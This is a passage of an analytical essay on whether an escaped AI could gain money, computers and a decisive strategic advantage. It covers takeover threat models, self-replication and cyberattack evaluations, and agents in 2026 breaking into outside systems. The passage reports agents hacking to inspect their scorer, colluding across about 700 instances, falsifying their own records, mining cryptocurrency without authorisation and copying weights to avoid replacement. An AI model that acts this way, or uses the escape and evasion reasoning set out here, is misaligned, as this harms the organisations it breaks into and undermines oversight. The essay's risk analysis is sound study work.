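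Barak and Edelman applied a similar test to Bostrom's six superpowers. They thought AI would probably become very good at hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In their view, though, these are the skills of engineers, scientists and managers rather than of leaders. They also expected AI to help improve AI. But if most progress comes from using more computing power, a system could not improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its software, and would have to acquire more hardware. They doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, and gave the example of a person trying to persuade a dog to give up a bone.

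Their criticism focused on strategizing. Looking further ahead takes more skill and data, but distant events are also harder to predict. Beyond a certain point, they argued, even the most sophisticated planner can do no better than someone using simple rules of thumb. This would make long, intricate plans much less useful in the real world than in chess.

Barak and Edelman illustrated the point with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser suggests decisions that people can evaluate, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can assess until it is complete, much as the only justification for sacrificing a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of possible moves. They doubted that boards would trust a machine so blindly, and saw little evidence that such strategies would succeed.

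Barak and Edelman also cited Swedish army tests of cognitive ability as a sign that it helps less with long-range decisions than with other work. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

The Swedish figures show who gets each job, but not how much better a cleverer person would do it. The average score of company heads rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85 in the larger groups. Companies may therefore find ability more useful as decisions get bigger, although higher pay at larger companies could also attract more able people.

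Unpredictability is a problem for the AI's opponents as well as the AI, so a system that saw no further ahead than they did could still win by noticing changes sooner and responding better. It would not need an intricate plan, because money, computers and access to other people's systems are useful in almost any future. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore good evidence against a detailed secret plan that unfolds over years, but weaker evidence against a system that gathers resources and waits for an opportunity.

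In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished more sharply between capability and power, which they defined as the ability to change one's environment. They argued that people gained their power from technology, without any change in their biology, and that people should worry less about how intelligent AI becomes than about how much power they give it. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they thought people were already close to the limit that chance imposes on both tasks.

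Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, an AI could still find human helpers, because it does not have to persuade the average person. If only one person in a hundred thousand would agree to a request, a system that could approach ten million people would find about a hundred who would. Unlike Barak and Edelman's dog owner, who has to deal with one particular dog, an AI could try someone else after a refusal, though it would risk being reported by the person who refused.

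Later work has weakened one of Barak and Edelman's supporting claims. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. In 2025 DeepSeek described R1, a model it had trained largely this way to solve mathematical and programming problems. Success at such problems is easy to check, so R1 fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would be strongest at work that people can judge on its own merits, but it does not show that the same training would produce a good long-term strategist.

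### People with tools

Barak and Edelman also thought it was a mistake to compare an AI with unaided people. They thought a more realistic contest would be between an AI with long-term plans and people using AI tools that have no such plans, for example to write secure software. Grace similarly argued that an AI artist would have been far faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps not much faster than a person using an image generator in late 2022.

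One of Grace's readers replied that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI. The person would become the slowest part of the team. Grace had already suggested that this kind of slowness matters less on longer tasks. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head has an advantage over someone who needs a calculator when comparing prices in a shop, but hardly any when buying a house, because finding the calculator takes a tiny part of the total time. She expected people with tools to keep up best on large, important tasks such as advanced science, and to do worse in situations that change quickly.

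Speed is therefore a greater danger in a cyberattack that lasts minutes than in a research race that lasts years. A research race gives people time to check what their tools produce before relying on it. During a cyberattack, they may have to let the tools act without approval, and so trust AI systems whose values they cannot verify.

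## How far ability can make up for a poor start

Bostrom treated ability and starting resources as close to substitutes, while most of his critics treat them as complements. A formula that economists use for production covers both positions and shows how much depends on the choice between them. Let A be a system's ability, R its resources, and P the power that the two give it together:

P = [0.5 A<sup>r</sup> + 0.5 R<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

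The number r sets how well ability and resources can replace each other. When r is 1, a unit of ability is always worth a unit of resources. As r falls, a shortage of either input reduces power more. Once r is below zero, the scarcer input caps power, however much there is of the other.

A system with A = 100 and R = 1, perhaps a program that has just escaped onto one rented machine, faces an organisation with A = 10 and R = 10. The organisation's power is 10 at every value of r.

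| Value of r | Power of the system | Ability it would need to match the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 19 |
| 0.5 | About 30 | About 28 |
| Approaching 0 | 10 | 100 |
| −1 | 1.98 | No amount is enough |

At r = −1, greater ability alone can never raise the system's power above 2. Ten times as much ability would raise it by less than 1%, while a second rented machine would almost double it.

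Nobody can measure these units, so the formula illustrates the disagreement but can't predict anything. The equal weights are arbitrary, and R lumps together money, laboratories and soldiers. The value of r probably also differs between routes to power. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposed asking what "material precursors" each route needs. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. A clever system with few resources would naturally choose a route where cleverness matters most, so the highest r among the routes that could actually lead to domination matters more than the average.

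### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, argued that people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from a little more of it. He compared intelligence to the pilots of an air force, which gains little by hiring more of them once it has run out of planes. He listed five things that could play the part of the planes:

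- Speed of the outside world: cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Need for data: particle physicists have many ingenious theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are chaotic, and even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
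- Constraints from humans: laws, the rules for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei was writing about AI that does what people want, so the list needs adjusting for a system that seeks domination. He noted that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm anyone. A hostile one could ignore the rules on clinical trials, so some human constraints would bind it less. But it would face another constraint, because people who discovered its aims would try to stop it.

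He also expected the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as researchers used intelligence to find more ways around them. For example, they might build a bigger accelerator, or develop laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on live animals. In the formula, this means r starts low and rises.

Amodei's best evidence that a lack of insight can limit progress comes from biology, where he once worked. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Small groups, often the same people repeatedly, made many of the discoveries he considered most important. He guessed that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. However, Amodei's AI runs experiments by controlling equipment in existing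 laboratories or instructing people, so its ability makes up for a shortage of scientists but not of laboratories.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubted that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these obstacles. That is a fair reply to the claim that the obstacles are permanent, but even a few years' delay would help a system's opponents.

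### What a poor start costs

A second simple model shows how delay lowers the chance of success. Suppose a system needs resources worth $1 trillion before it can challenge governments, and that it grows by repeatedly doubling its resources. It needs about 30 doublings if it starts with $1,000 and about 10 if it starts with $1 billion. If there is a 5% chance during each doubling that someone stops the system, it succeeds about 21% of the time from the poorer start (0.95<sup>30</sup>) and about 60% of the time from the richer one (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

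A poor start therefore increases an AI's risk of being caught, as well as slowing it down. Thinking faster might shorten each doubling of its resources, but would not necessarily reduce that risk, since a bank can notice a theft that takes a minute as well as one that takes a week.

Ability could also make up for this by reducing the risk of each doubling. The poor system would match the rich one's 60% chance if it cut that risk from 5% to about 1.7%. This threefold improvement seems achievable for a system far cleverer than people, but an equally clever system that started with $1 billion would get it too, and its chance would rise to about 84%.

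The 5% figure is invented, although the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly people notice such activity. The risk also probably rises as the system gets richer, since small thefts may attract little attention but no one can control half a trillion dollars quietly. If the risk were 1% for each of the first twenty doublings and 5% for each of the last ten, the poor system would succeed about 49% of the time, not far behind the rich one. The disadvantage of a poor start therefore depends mostly on how risky the early doublings are.

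Pimpale defines "breakout time" as how long someone must control a superintelligence before they can dominate the world. An employee who had control for a few hours could use only the fastest routes to dominance. Pimpale also separates capabilities that work when everyone knows about them, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only in secret. An AI company's hidden swarm of drones would lose most of its value once the government found out. An AI with a poor start has to rely on secrecy for longer.

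### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers a way to measure how much ability can make up for missing resources, because the stronger player can "give odds" by starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur, describes playing such games against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. By the usual rating formula, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

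Playing against the chess engine Stockfish, titotal tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By standard piece values, titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights left 27 points to 18, which raised the advantage from 30% to 50% and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. With Stockfish missing two bishops, titotal won about half the games. With Stockfish missing only a rook, titotal needed about fifty attempts to win once. titotal concluded that a large enough shortage of resources will defeat any level of intelligence.

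Stockfish was a poor choice for this test because it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. A player who starts a queen down can win only if the opponent makes mistakes, so it needs to steer the game towards positions where mistakes are likely. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since built versions for this task, partly by training them on games that start with pieces missing.

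In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had a chess program play without its queen against a fixed opponent. The program chooses moves by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies. With ordinary search, its win rate rose from 23% to 35% when it examined 800 positions per move instead of 100, but fell to 25% at 20,000. The deeper search found replies that a weaker opponent would have missed, so the program gave up on moves that would have worked. Joshi's method stops updating the mixture of replies assigned to the opponent after a set number of visits to a position, but keeps improving the program's own moves. With this method, the win rate rose from 37% to 58% and then to 82% over the same three search sizes.

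Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela odds programs, posted several of the results on a chess forum. Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that the version without a queen breaks even with an opponent rated 2767 on the website Lichess, in games of about three minutes a side. Titotal's Lichess rating for fast games was 1200. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), also report matches against some of the world's best players.

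| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for each player | Result for Leela | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players | Very fast ("bullet") | Drawn match | Kaufman |
| A knight | Nakamura | Fast ("blitz") | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
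| A rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in more than 400 games at that speed. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, according to a computer check of the players' moves, and some people lost with an accuracy above 90%. Leela ran on a home computer and played up to a dozen of those games at once.

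The losing side in titotal's experiment was therefore much further from the limit of what ability could do than it looked. But the results also support titotal's broader point. Leela's developers estimated that humans played about 600 rating points better against an engine missing a rook in 90-minute games than in three-minute ones. They also estimated that an even match for the engine in a slow game at these odds would be a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, so the best grandmasters should still win.

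Some handicaps are too large for a strong player to overcome, even against a weak one. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a person who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess described eventually beating a version of the program that started without its bishops and knights. After a few exchanges, the program had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. Ability can make up for missing pieces over a wide range, but here the program had too few left to benefit much from calculating far better than the beginner.

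It is uncertain how far these chess results apply to real conflicts. Titotal noted that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But an AI that still depended on people for its electricity could be at a far greater disadvantage against armies than a chess player without a queen. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, whereas a chess player knows from the first move who the opponent is. Leela also had practice that an AI attempting a takeover would lack. Its versions had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and its skill at winning from behind came largely from training for that particular contest.

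### Forecasting as a test of strategy

Strategists need to judge what will happen, and forecasting tournaments measure how accurate such judgements are. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not forecast much better than trained people, and Barak and Edelman doubted that extra intelligence helps much with long-range strategy. The 2026 tournament results are the best test of these claims so far.

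In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still outperformed AI models, and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) describes a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which suggested that AI systems had already caught up with "superforecasters", the people with the best records. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

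Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautioned that tournament wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. The forecaster thought that AI's main advantage was the amount of research it could do, since half an hour of its work might take a person a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Developers can also have a system forecast past events using only what was known beforehand, then adjust its instructions and try again. Human forecasters cannot practise this way because they cannot forget what happened.

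AI matching human forecasters is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that it would not do much better than them. But the limit on forecasting accuracy may be higher than they supposed. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. If differences in skill among people can extend the useful range of a forecast fivefold, the best people have probably not reached the limit.

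Strategy also requires forecasts of what will happen if something else happens, which are harder to make. Someone planning a bank robbery needs to know what the police will do if the alarm goes off, and a general estimate of how often banks are robbed won't help much. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Predicting what an action would cause is harder still, because two events can occur together without either causing the other.

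Forecasts can nevertheless be worth a lot of money. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. That is about sixteen doublings, or one every two weeks, which suggests that the early steps in the growth model can be quick, at least for a person with a legal account. It was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user could expect. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which began with a $100,000 portfolio on the same site, had gained 6% since June. Summer would need another nineteen doublings to reach $1 trillion, and Kalshi's other customers do not have that much to lose.

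Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the founder of a forecasting company who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, while allowing that this might be luck. The stock market could absorb far more money, but an AI that wanted to use forecasting against people would face opponents who could use it too. Hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, and Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government. Forecasting gives an AI a strategic advantage only to the extent that it forecasts better than the tools its opponents can buy.

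### The Spanish conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) presents three historical cases as suggestive for AI. In each, a small group overcame enormous disadvantages. The cases are the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was responding to the idea that anyone who takes over the world must first become more powerful than everyone else combined. He stressed that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

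Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, by Kokotajlo's count. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops for his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. But Kokotajlo reports that 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors fought beside the Spaniards, who made up about 1% of their own side. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a city that had been considering rebellion before Cortés took shelter there.

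Historians put much of the emphasis on these allies and on disease. Smallpox killed people on both sides at Tenochtitlan and caused general chaos. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two Inca brothers. Replying to a reader, Kokotajlo accepted that such disarray may have been necessary, but he thought it was common enough that this weakened his case only slightly.

The alliances are the part of the story most relevant to whether ability can replace resources. Suppose a newcomer with one unit of strength faces a society with 200. If it persuades half of that society to join it, the balance becomes 101 to 100. The newcomer has gained almost no strength of its own, and needs only the skill to find people who already want to fight each other. After the war, the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the region.

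Smallpox supports the opposite reading, because the Spaniards could not have created it through skill if they had arrived without it. Although they were few, they also started with steel weapons, cannon, ships and a kingdom across the ocean that could send more.

Other expeditions failed, including that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, more than Pizarro had. Only four of them survived. An estimate of how often small groups succeed would have to count such expeditions. The comparison with AI is closest where a society is already divided and one side sees the newcomer as a useful partner. An AI that has been given responsibilities fits this description better than one that strangers have just met online.

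## Whether a system online could gain money and computers

A system that has escaped onto the internet must keep itself running before it can grow quickly by finding allies, as Cortés did. It needs machines, an income to pay for them, accounts for holding and spending the money, and time before anyone notices. Two of Bostrom's six abilities, hacking and economic productivity, could supply most of this. Neither has to reach superpower level, because a system trying only to survive has to earn or steal just slightly more than it spends.

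### What one copy costs to run

To run somewhere new, an AI model needs a computer with enough fast memory to hold its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran several open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. A model with 27 billion weights ran on one A100, an Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. One with 122 billion ran on two H100s, each with the same amount of memory. Kimi K2, one of the biggest open-weight models, has about a trillion weights and was published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025. At the 122-billion-weight model's ratio of weights to memory, it would need about sixteen H100s, or two ordinary AI servers.

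Rental prices for these processors vary, so the table assumes a round $2 an hour for each, running continuously. At $4 an hour, every figure would double.

| Model | Processors | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion weights) | 1 | About $1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion weights) | 2 | About $2,900 |
| A model with a trillion weights | About 16 | About $23,000 |

The money would buy more than one worker, because a server can handle many requests at once. Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce works out at about fifteen workers per H100. Sixteen H100s might therefore support a couple of hundred workers, though a small operation would probably use its machines less efficiently than OpenAI does.

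Stolen machines would cost nothing, but few would be suitable for running a large model. A typical home computer has far too little fast memory, and splitting one model across thousands of homes would make it very slow. The millions of hijacked computers in Ord's scenario could send messages and steal passwords, but they probably could not run many copies of the system.

On the other hand, two servers are easy to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster that nobody monitors. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights, it might be impossible to stop everyone from using them. If only a small group had a copy, the authorities might prevent it from spreading, but it would be extremely hard to verify that no other copy existed.

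### The rogue replication threat model

In 2024 METR described a danger it called rogue replication, in which AI agents operating without human control would get money and computing power, copy themselves onto new machines, and adapt to attempts to shut them down. METR treated this as a separate class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, explains that other dangerous abilities make existing risks worse, while this one would put AI systems entirely beyond human oversight. A developer can normally stop a model by switching off its own servers, but that would not stop copies running on other people's servers.

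Ord had already pointed out that an AI could turn money and computers directly into more copies of itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that the copies best at hiding and earning would outlast others, so the population would become harder to remove even if no copy planned this.

*The Closing Window* concludes that shutting down a dangerous system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult. It also allows that some replicating systems might spread widely without being able to do much harm. Many computer viruses have survived for years without doing much harm. Agents scattered across rented servers might be just as hard to eradicate and still hold only a tiny share of the world's processors. Their opponents would control most of the supply and could check buyers more carefully once they knew about the problem, so the agents' position might get worse with time. Rogue replication could therefore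 be the first stage of a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, but a system could replicate successfully and still get no further.

AI developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules as models have improved at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

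### Tests of copying

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the skills involved with a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new machines, and keeping it running there. One requires the model to pass the identity checks that financial services use, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

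All of this happened in controlled settings with simplified tasks, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of five steps would pass all five only about 8% of the time. It could retry after a failure, but a failed identity check or a rejected payment leaves a record.

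In the third quarter of 2025, models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves and keeping access to the new machines. Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested these weaker skills in one continuous run, telling a model to break into another computer, install a complete working copy of a model there, and start it. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36, and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48, although it is small enough to run on a single processor.

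These counts exclude runs in which the model refused. The 122-billion-weight Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the remaining 47. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which their developers keep on private servers. The experiment therefore shows that they can install a model elsewhere, but not that they could copy their own weights off those servers.

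In the longest trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt and left it alone. It copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine. If every copy kept making others at that pace, the number would double about every 54 minutes and pass 100 million in just over a day.

Nothing like that could happen outside the laboratory, because the copies would run out of suitable targets first. The researchers gave each target a single easy flaw, no defences, and the expensive processor that the model needed. The experiment shows that a system can now copy itself quickly and without human help. How far it could spread depends on how many poorly protected machines have the right hardware, which the experiment did not measure.

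A model that can replicate itself may not try to. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite experiments in which some models tried to copy their weights after learning that their developers would replace them. They also cite experiments in which more than half of the tested models attempted replication when researchers put them under operational pressure.

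### Attacks on simulated networks

Taking over an organisation's network is much harder than breaking into a machine with one known kind of flaw. To test the harder task, AISI built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control of a company's network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

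A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI gave the models access to the networks and told them to attack. No defenders were working against them, the networks lacked common security tools, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The lack of a penalty for setting off alarms matters a great deal for an escaped system, because one running on two rented servers may lose both if it attracts attention, while a criminal gang can try again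 after a failed break-in.

An attacker on the internet can look for weak targets, so it may not matter that banks are hard to break into. But weak targets seldom own many AI chips, which this attacker needs most. The companies with thousands of H100s are mainly cloud providers and AI developers, which spend heavily on security. A small firm might still have a cloud account, and an attacker who took it over could rent processors at the firm's expense until the bill arrived.

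AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. The November 2025 estimate was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that rogue replication requires the ability to do tasks that would take a person weeks, and noted that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of finishing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the length of software tasks that models can finish grew at the rate AISI measured for cyber tasks, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, about two years after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Newer models have improved faster than that trend, so it could happen sooner.

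### Paid work

Honest work would attract less attention than theft, which puts a system in conflict with its victims from the first day. The best measure of how much paid work AI agents can do is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, and represents more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent has to complete each project from start to finish. According to Scale Labs, three reviewers then compare the result with a professional's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is good enough.

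The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

These results make it possible to estimate whether an escaped system could pay its rent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. At that price, a system with a monthly bill of $23,000 would need about 39 accepted projects a month. If it matched Fable 5's success rate, it would have to attempt about 240, as many as the index contains. About 200 customers a month would receive work they could not use, and many would complain or refuse to pay.

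Earning money would be harder for an open-weight model. AISI reported in 2025 that open models were between four and eight months behind the best closed ones. The index's leader before the July update scored 4.17%, and a system at that level would need more than 900 attempts a month. A system could improve its chances by bidding only for work it did well, such as programming, but many other people would be offering the same service. Anyone can legally run the same open-weight model, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of the computing. A rogue copy would have the same costs as its rivals and would also have to hide, so it would have little profit to grow with unless it was better than the models everyone could use.

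The scores probably overstate how ready agents are to earn a living. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) found the tasks in the index and two similar tests too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs. A freelancer also has to find clients, find out what they want, deal with changes and persuade them to pay. The same caution applies to the test that Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* presents as a measure of long professional tasks with results that graders can verify. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of its 122 tasks, and several others pass more than 40%. Nobody has published a comparable record of an agent that found its own customers and covered its costs for months.

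An escaped system would also lack the legal account that let Theo Summer bet on his forecasts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between AI and cryptocurrency, reports that models could set up machines at a cloud provider but had particular trouble with identity verification. An escaped system could hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone can open without proving who they are, but most large cloud companies want to know who their customers are. A human accomplice could lend the system a name, so recruiting people would help it earn money.

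The financial system may become easier for AI to use. AISI examined more than 1,000 published tools that connect AI systems to financial services and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new ones increasingly let the AI carry out transactions instead of only reading data. Because people build these tools for agents working on their behalf, a system entrusted with someone's account would benefit immediately, while an escaped one would still need an account to connect to.

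### The break-ins of 2026

During 2026 several companies discovered that their agents had entered other organisations' systems. Most of the cases began in security tests. The agents had instructions to break into practice targets, and mistakes in the set-up let them reach real ones. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* give the main facts:

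| Developer | What its agents reached | What they obtained | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, on 11–13 July | Access to internal systems | Hugging Face detected it within days; OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |
| OpenAI | A public portal for Australian Medicare statistics, on 18 June | No personal information | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
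| Google | Three companies, in May | Entry with working passwords | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations, in four cases | User data and control of some accounts; in one case real systems installed harmful software | Anthropic found three by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and disclosed them on 30 July |
| Meta | One company | No gain reported | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |

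Other attempts failed, including some on the websites of the US Education Department's civil rights office and Canada's national archive. The research group Transluce attributed the attempts on the civil rights office's site to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, but could not confidently attribute those on the archive's site.

The Hugging Face case involved by far the largest number of agents. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that OpenAI had meant to keep the test off the internet. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined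 the attack. Together they did things that none could have done alone.

The agents were trying to get a passing mark on their test, often because the task was impossible. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked their work. If so, the agents broke in to find information, not to gain money or computers. The attack is good evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but weak evidence that they want resources of their own. It also doesn't show that they would have been unable to gain resources if they had tried.

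Two other cases come closer to acquiring resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. METR mentions a compromise of that infrastructure after the Hugging Face attack, but did not investigate it. In the earlier case, researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba noted in December 2025 that ROME, an agent they had built, had made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing power into money. Hindustan Times does not report that ROME earned anything.

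### From entry to growth

None of these agents is known to have left a copy of itself running on an outsider's machines after its developer stopped the test. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The agents ran on OpenAI's processors, so they could act only as long as OpenAI's system kept running them. A rogue system would first have to find other processors, and the break-ins did not test whether an agent could do that.

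The Medicare case took more than three months to become public and the Google cases about four, but these delays do not show that a rogue system would have months to prepare. A company can learn of a problem long before the public does. An intruder who stays is also easier to notice than one who leaves, because a copy that has to run every day uses electricity and network capacity that somebody is billed for. However, a single careful agent might have lasted longer than the Hugging Face agents, which were unusually conspicuous because hundreds of them attacked one company at once.

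Agents do appear able to hide their actions on a small scale. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. But the changes were all minor, and the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program that they imagined would check their work. A rogue system would have to deceive security staff, banks and cloud companies for as long as it wanted to grow.

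The 2026 cases also cannot provide the missing figure in the growth model, which is the chance that someone stops a system during each doubling of its resources. The public knows only about the break-ins that somebody discovered, so ten known cases could mean that people catch nearly every intruder or only one in fifty.

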